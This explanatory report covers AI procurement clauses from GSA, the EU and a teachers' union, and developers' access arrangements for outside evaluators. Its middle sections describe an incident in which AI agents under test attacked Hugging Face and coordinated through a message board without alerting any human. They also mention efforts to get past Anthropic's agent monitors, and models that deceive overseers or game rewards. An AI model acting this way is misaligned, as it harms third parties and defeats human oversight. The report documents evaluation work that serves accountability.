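The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, so its standard terms affect many vendors. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), its first draft of an AI clause, appeared in March. The draft let the government run automated tests at any time, with its own questions, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and required vendors to supply the tools for these tests.

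Vendors objected to much of the draft. GSA published a revision on June 17 and took comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). Under the revision, contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were still unhappy.

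GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a policy that applies until the agency withdraws it or writes it into its regulations. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause took effect on October 19 and that officials may add it to existing contracts. It covers language models that the government buys, but not those that a contractor uses only internally. If an agency pays a consultant for a report, the clause therefore gives the agency no rights over a chatbot the consultant used to help write the report.

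The final version keeps the government's right to test the deployed system. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), however, contractors now have to make only "best efforts" to provide the tools for testing. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

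The final clause also overrides the vendor's terms of service, including click-through terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An employee can't waive the agency's right to test by clicking "I agree." The contractor must report its material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

If a system records the steps it takes to reach an answer, the contractor must provide a summary of them. The summary covers intermediate actions, the choice of model and the sources retrieved, and the government can get it through an API. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This caveat is sensible, but the summary can still show that a wrong answer came from an outdated web page.

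At the end of the contract, the contractor must delete the government's data, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that might need to investigate a past decision should therefore export its logs before the deletion.

### Change notices and time to test

A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that worsens the model's performance, truthfulness or safeguards. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after users first encountered it. A contractor that never measures its system may not identify such changes at all. A buyer could reduce this problem by requiring, in the same clause, the hourly checks that Chauvin and colleagues priced at about $0.52 a year.

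The clause deals with planned replacements separately. Before retiring a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. Zava, who writes about managing AI in companies, recommends that private buyers ask for the same. Buyers can't tell from advance notice alone whether the new model works for their purposes.

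Thirty days is enough for some comparisons. If the old model gets 10% of questions wrong and the city wants to detect a rise to 15%, the formula used earlier for comparing two groups gives a sample of about 680 answers from each model. Marking all the answers at two minutes each takes about 45 hours. To detect a rise to only 12%, the city would need about 3,800 answers from each model and more than 250 hours of marking, which is too much for one employee in a month. Asking both models the same questions can reduce these numbers. A buyer that wants to detect small differences should write and agree on the questions and the marking key before any notice arrives.

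The contractor often doesn't decide when a model is retired. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Under GSA's clause, a contractor that relies on another company's model has five business days to pass on such a notice, so the agency might hear on October 7, with 54 days left. The contractor must then make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. OpenAI was also due to shut down its Evals service, which customers used to run tests, on November 30. Zava advises buyers to check the retirement dates of their testing tools as well.

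### The European model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model contract clauses, which a network of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with support from the European Commission. One version covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, and a lighter version covers other AI. The clauses build on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018.

| Part | Department of Energy | GSA | EU, high-risk version |
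|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Uses, limits and risks; system prompts on request | Documentation and testing methods on request | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| Audit | Contractor tests; methods and results on request | Government may test the deployed system | Buyer may have the supplier's compliance audited |
| Logs | Features that let the department log and audit | Summary of recorded steps, through an API | Automatic recording of events |
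| Change notice | In advance, for material changes | Within seven days of identifying harm; 15 or 30 days to compare models | Through updated documentation |
| Onward disclosure | Clause is silent | March draft: none unless the law requires it | Information for a public register of AI systems |
| Remedy | Cure period, withheld payment, termination | Suspension at any time; limited liability for costs | Corrective action; payment and liability left to the main contract |

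The European clauses also require the supplier to help the buyer explain how the system reached an individual decision. Neither American text has an equivalent. Such an explanation could help a rejected applicant much more than a benchmark score would, because it concerns that person's case.

A contract can also take effect sooner than the law. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but a Spanish ministry that signed these clauses today could get logs as soon as its system went into use. But the clauses include no penalty for a supplier that ignores them, so the main contract has to provide one.

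GSA's approach to releasing contractors' documents to outside parties deserves some suspicion. The March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. That would have given vendors something close to the assurance of privacy the Supreme Court discussed in *Argus Leader*, and would have made those documents harder to obtain under FOIA. The same draft treated the government's test questions and methods as government data, and a vendor would have difficulty claiming the government's test results as its confidential information. An agency could still argue against releasing the questions on the grounds that vendors would be able to train their models to pass.

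### When the vendor doesn't control the model

A reseller can promise an agency only the information it can get from the developer. Vought acknowledges that this depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and he tells agencies to take that into account. His advice is realistic, but it leaves agencies without a remedy if the developer refuses.

Buyers usually respond with a flowdown, a term that makes a contractor impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The Energy Department's clause flows down to subcontractors at every level. That works if the subcontractor is a small software firm that wants the business, but a small vendor can't realistically make Anthropic or OpenAI accept the department's terms.

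Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that GSA's June draft would also apply to developers and operators who may not be parties to the main contract. Open-weight models raised a harder problem, because a vendor can download one without making any agreement with its developer that could carry new duties. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flowdown duties for developers of these models unworkable. Nvidia argued that obligations should attach to the data, regardless of who made the model.

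GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument, and the final clause counts a supplier as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. This definition suits a clause about protecting data but is less suited to verification, because the company that knows most about the model may have no duties under the clause. For example, if a vendor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never sees the prompts. The developer may also have no duties when a cloud company hosts a closed model and doesn't share the conversations with the developer.

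The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, so the government can at least pursue the contractor. Before choosing a bidder, a smaller buyer could ask each one for a copy of the information terms in its agreement with the developer. If a bidder can't show any, the buyer knows it won't get answers about the model beyond what the model card says. Zava suggests asking for the developer's retirement notice as well as the contractor's proposed dates.

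A reseller doesn't need the developer for some information, because the reseller wrote or at least received the system prompt, chose the data sources and set the filters. It therefore has a poor case for refusing the items in the sample clause on the grounds that they belong to the developer, except perhaps the developer's test results.

### The teachers' union standard

Schools buy AI too, and many districts have little bargaining power. The American Federation of Teachers, a large US union, is trying to negotiate for them through its training academy, the National Academy for AI Instruction. Anthropic signed the academy's agreement, the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), in October 2026.

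The standard has ten binding principles, and a company must meet all of them to comply. It lasts for two years and continues only if both sides renew it in writing. The academy can end a company's participation if the company does not fix a material breach in time.

Companies that sign must also offer the protections to any American school district that licenses their educational products. They have 90 days to make the terms available, and must then work diligently to add them to the agreement of each district that asks. This could save a small district months of negotiation. But a company may reword the protections when adding them to an existing agreement, so a district should compare the new wording with the original, especially on audits and reporting.

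The standard defines an educational product narrowly, as one primarily designed and marketed for students, teachers and administrators, who use it through accounts under an agreement with the school. It expressly excludes general-purpose tools for tasks such as office work, search and programming, even if a school has licensed them. It probably doesn't cover a teacher who drafts report cards in an ordinary chatbot or a pupil who uses a free account at home. Anthropic's signature also doesn't bind a tutoring company that builds its product on Claude. The district would have to get that company to sign or put the terms in its contract with the company.

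The first principle forbids companies to use prompts, responses, uploaded files or metadata from schools to train or benchmark their models, even with names removed, with one narrow exception for safety and security. The ban protects students, but it also generally stops developers from using real classroom conversations to measure how often their tutors are wrong. Developers may use de-identified technical data to monitor overall performance, which could reveal slow or failed responses but probably not algebra mistakes. A district that wants an error rate will need to use invented conversations or run its own test, which the ban doesn't prevent because it applies only to companies.

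The academy decides whether its own funders have broken the standard. When the union launched it in July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided the $23 million. Microsoft promised $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million, partly in technical support, while Anthropic gave $500,000 for the first year. This funding is a good reason for a district to put its own right to end the contract in its agreement instead of relying on the academy to act, even though the terms are public and the funding doesn't make them weak.

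### What buyers do in practice

A clause can't help when a purchase bypasses the people who would insert it. For the 2024 paper "Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI", Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of seven American cities and found that AI often enters a city without a conventional procurement process. This can easily happen when a tool is free, costs too little to require bids, or arrives as a new feature in software the city already has. A city could close part of this gap by attaching a one-page information clause to every software purchase and renewal, whatever the price.

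Hickok interviewed more than 20 procurement professionals from different agencies and jurisdictions. All of them wanted meaningful transparency and robust evaluation, and they said independent evaluations should take place before a purchase. The interviewees were few and had agreed to talk about the subject, so the interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Even so, their answers suggest that buyers know what to ask for and that something else keeps them from getting it.

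Vendors do not always answer the question they are asked. In one of the 39 FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined, the vendor answered a question about performance by stating how much time its product saved. A buyer can give such an answer zero points while it is still comparing bids, but it has little reason to send the form back once it has chosen the product.

Enforcement may be the weakest part. Hickok describes a complaint to OMB in which a coalition that included Hickok's own organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that Grok violated the executive order on neutral AI. The coalition gave examples of Grok producing conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, by March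 2026 the administration had imposed no such consequences and was expanding its use of Grok.

A very low price can also weaken a remedy. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok to the federal government for 42 cents per agency over 18 months, and OpenAI had a contract for $1. Withholding payment would put little pressure on either company. After a termination for cause, GSA's clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing its system at 25% of the value of the affected order, which would be about ten cents on a 42-cent order. A buyer that accepts a nearly free product needs a remedy that doesn't depend on the price, such as a fixed sum for each missed deadline or the right to suspend the service and announce why.

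Zava recommends testing the contract's rights during the pilot. A city could run its own questions on the live assistant, export a week of logs, and ask for the record behind one wrong answer. If the vendor can't provide these, the city can fix the problem or choose another product before it pays for the full contract.

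## Access that developers grant to outside evaluators

A purchase contract seldom lets a buyer see how a developer trained a model or how the model behaved when the developer's staff used it. Outsiders can usually see this only if the developer invites them. Developers have invited outsiders on a small scale for years, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices.

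### From structured access to access levels

In the 2022 book chapter "Structured access", the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use models through a cloud service without giving them a copy. Researchers at the time were debating whether to publish powerful models or keep them private. Under Shevlane's proposal, developers would keep models on their own servers, so they could block dangerous uses and users couldn't remove the blocks by altering the model. OpenAI had offered its GPT-3 model in roughly this way since 2020.

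Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse. But the same restrictions hamper safety research, because researchers who can't inspect or alter a model can't study much of what goes on inside it. For "Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models" (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager tallied the kinds of access that published safety studies had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that a lack of access often limited research, but that needs varied greatly between fields. They recommended research APIs that would give each project the minimum access it required. For instance, a study of biased answers might need only many cheap queries, while a study of how a model stores facts would need access to the model's internal activity.

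Two papers from January 2026 present scales based on these ideas. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. The level of access matters most when an evaluator looks for a dangerous ability and doesn't find it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it means if the evaluator finds nothing |
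|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | The evaluator's own prompts did not bring out the ability |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The model probably shows the ability rarely, if at all, under the settings tested |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | The model probably lacks the ability, if retraining did not bring it out either |

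Evaluators need far less access to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. If the model writes working code for a cyberattack, one transcript is enough to show the ability, whatever the evaluators' level of access.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits, rather than access, on a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They suggest the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An evaluator with AL3 access for two days might still reach only a low assurance level, because two days is too short to check what the company has chosen to show.

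### Testing before release

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a model's release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those groups tested abilities such as hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving overseers.

Developers have separately given outside evaluators more access to information. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR some unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and arranged interviews with key employees. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member tried to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

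Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An evaluator who receives only the model can't examine those procedures, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but an incident in July 2026 supports its argument.

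### Six days at OpenAI

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Testing models before release would therefore not have covered this one.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

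On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behavior?

METR had proposed questions much like the first six in a post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's other products would probably care more about the questions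 the agreement excluded than those it covered.

The plan was for the evaluators to spend two days on site. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also provided a copy of an improvised message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The researchers had both the board's messages and the transcripts, so they could check one against the other. During a second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could find the senders of only three of these in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then estimated from a larger check that the transcripts included the senders of roughly 30% of the attack messages. The first two drafts of the report were therefore based on less than a third of the agents'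 activity in the attack.

The researchers told OpenAI what they would need to verify a more complete set. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and this time traced 99 to an agent in the transcripts, though in a few cases they couldn't find the exact action. One untraced message in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages from agents missing from the transcripts. This is consistent with the researchers' estimate that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the researchers estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

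The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a check, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

With this material, the researchers could show that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They found strong evidence that agents often recognized their behavior as unintended. They also searched all the transcripts and found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

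The outside researchers were less certain about the causes. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the outside researchers couldn't test whether different instructions would change its behavior on the same task. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to request each dataset. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

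Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens. The team used about $400,000 of free API credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, search and summarize them. The model made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

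OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. The researchers could state whether any redaction had affected their conclusions, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

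METR acknowledges a subtler influence in a footnote. The researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the influence, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

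### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. It was also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

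OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Agreement | Material | Time | Who sets the questions | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team uses them | Began in October 2026 | METR, in its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
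| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months | Both sides: four agreed claims about whether models subvert oversight | Confidential information, including evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Two assessments planned, the second agreed only in outline | METR, within the chosen run | Confidential information |
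| OpenAI and Transluce | A few models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Both sides: how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals | Announced in November 2026 | Mainly OpenAI's needs in monitoring and debugging its training | Confidential information |

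The agreements differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to employees. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team had company laptops and desks, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners inside the largest banks.

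Apollo's team of six can talk freely only with OpenAI employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. Transluce's published terms list models, tests and documents but don't mention interviews.

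The redaction terms in METR's agreement with Anthropic look much stronger on paper. Anthropic can't veto publication and may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

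Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most detailed procedure for disputes. A disagreement over access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. But OpenAI makes the decision and must approve each member of Transluce's team.

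Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. METR's standard policy is also to take no payment for such assessments, although it accepts free API credits. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to operate without developers' fees.

### Whether invited evaluators can be independent

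Several critics objected that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack channels, where staff discuss their work. She argued that access to employees matters because they point out what evaluators have overlooked. A list of approved contacts makes such conversations less likely, since the evaluator may not know whom to ask for.

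Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, which may give him reason to be critical, but he had also seen an outside investigation from OpenAI's side.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak with people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Transluce, however, says its access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't final.

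Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the evaluators credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. But he concludes that the program doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An outside party should probably treat Goodfire's findings as technical help to OpenAI that may also inform the public.

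Anthropic's terms have weaknesses too. Its announcement described narrow grounds for redaction. But three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

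METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than leaving gaps unexplained. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one, so they have to trust its judgment, as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

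METR has shown that it will contradict a developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have had little reason to publish that second judgment.

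The longer-term worry is that a developer can decline to renew an evaluator's access. The evaluator's staff, reputation and fundraising may all come to depend on that access, even if neither side pays the other. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face report shows that careful researchers feel this pressure.

Personal and financial ties can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. This connection is indirect and doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but it is worth disclosing. Accenture's tie is more direct because it is also Anthropic's business partner and helps companies adopt Claude.

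Developers have some rules against such conflicts. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it assessed. Transluce will also report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with the conditions of other assessments.

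Developers can fairly reply that wider access brings security risks. Early in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and the key worked only for public models. But an evaluator working with several developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wants their secrets. This risk is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's own computers, as both companies do, but a weaker reason to restrict whom they can talk to.

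### How far this helps a union or a city

Almost all of these assessments concern training, internal use and the risk of losing control of a model. If METR found that OpenAI's largest training run had taught a model to deceive its graders, a city would have good reason to be cautious about products built on that model. But METR would not have tested the city's housing-aid assistant, so the city still wouldn't know how often the assistant gives the wrong income limit.

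Evaluations by invited outsiders are even less relevant to a union if the software that scores its members comes from a company that has never invited an evaluator. The union would probably learn more from the employer's records, as the Michigan researchers did from the hospital's.

Embedded evaluators can still help indirectly by checking claims that outsiders could not otherwise test, such as Anthropic's figure for how rarely Fable 5.1 got around restrictions during internal use. With access to the company's tools, METR's team could probably examine how Anthropic reached that figure and how much the monitors missed.

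Transluce's pilot may be more relevant to buyers. It examines whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. If Transluce finds that a test misses many cases, a procurement officer can give that test less weight when a vendor cites it. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters little to a city, which can only buy released models, but much more to people worried about incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

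Requesters can also copy some of the evaluators' methods. In August the researchers traced random messages from one set of records in another and discovered that OpenAI's first dataset was incomplete. A city could draw 100 conversations at random from its website's own record of chat sessions and look for each one in the vendor's export. If it found only 80, it would have reason to question the export before calculating an error rate from it. This check takes an afternoon and doesn't require access to the developer.

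Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A union can't repeat an assessment whose evidence is confidential, but if an evaluator publishes a test along with its findings, the union's own expert can try the test on the employer's system.

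A union or city can suggest questions to an evaluator, but the evaluator doesn't have to investigate them and may not have the access needed to answer them. Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

### Access that the law compels

Researchers who study social media in the European Union have a legal right that researchers who study AI developers mostly lack. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers two kinds of access:

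| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts about an election that anyone can see | Internal records of how the platform recommends posts |
| Who can ask | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at research organizations, after a regulator has approved them |
| Whom they ask | The platform | The regulator, which then makes the request |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections | Studying systemic risks or measures against them |

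Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. A platform can object to a request for non-public data if releasing it would seriously endanger the platform's security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to meet the request. By contrast, if OpenAI turns down Transluce's request for more access, Transluce can appeal only within OpenAI and its foundation.

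Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, went to court to enforce researchers' right to public data from the social network X. It won an interim order in February 2025, about two weeks before Germany's federal election, and X contested it. The group later asked for data on posts about Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, and X refused. In February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to provide access. The order also meant researchers could enforce this right in a German court, even though X's European headquarters are in Ireland.

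METR has access to far more information about Anthropic than Democracy Reporting International (DRI) was entitled to get from X. DRI was entitled only to material that users had already made public. But it chose its own subject, needed no invitation, and could take X to court when X refused access. It also had no reason to soften its findings in order to be invited back.

Such a right still takes time to enforce. The ruling came about two months before the Hungarian vote, and a slower court could easily have ruled too late to help researchers study the campaign. Regulators can add pressure through fines. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the same law, including obstacles to researchers' access to public data.

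Under this right, a researcher could probably collect what Grok posts publicly on X and count how often those posts contain false claims about voting. The right doesn't cover most of the systems that unions and cities ask about, such as a company's hiring tool or a city's housing-aid assistant, because neither is a very large platform and their answers aren't public posts.
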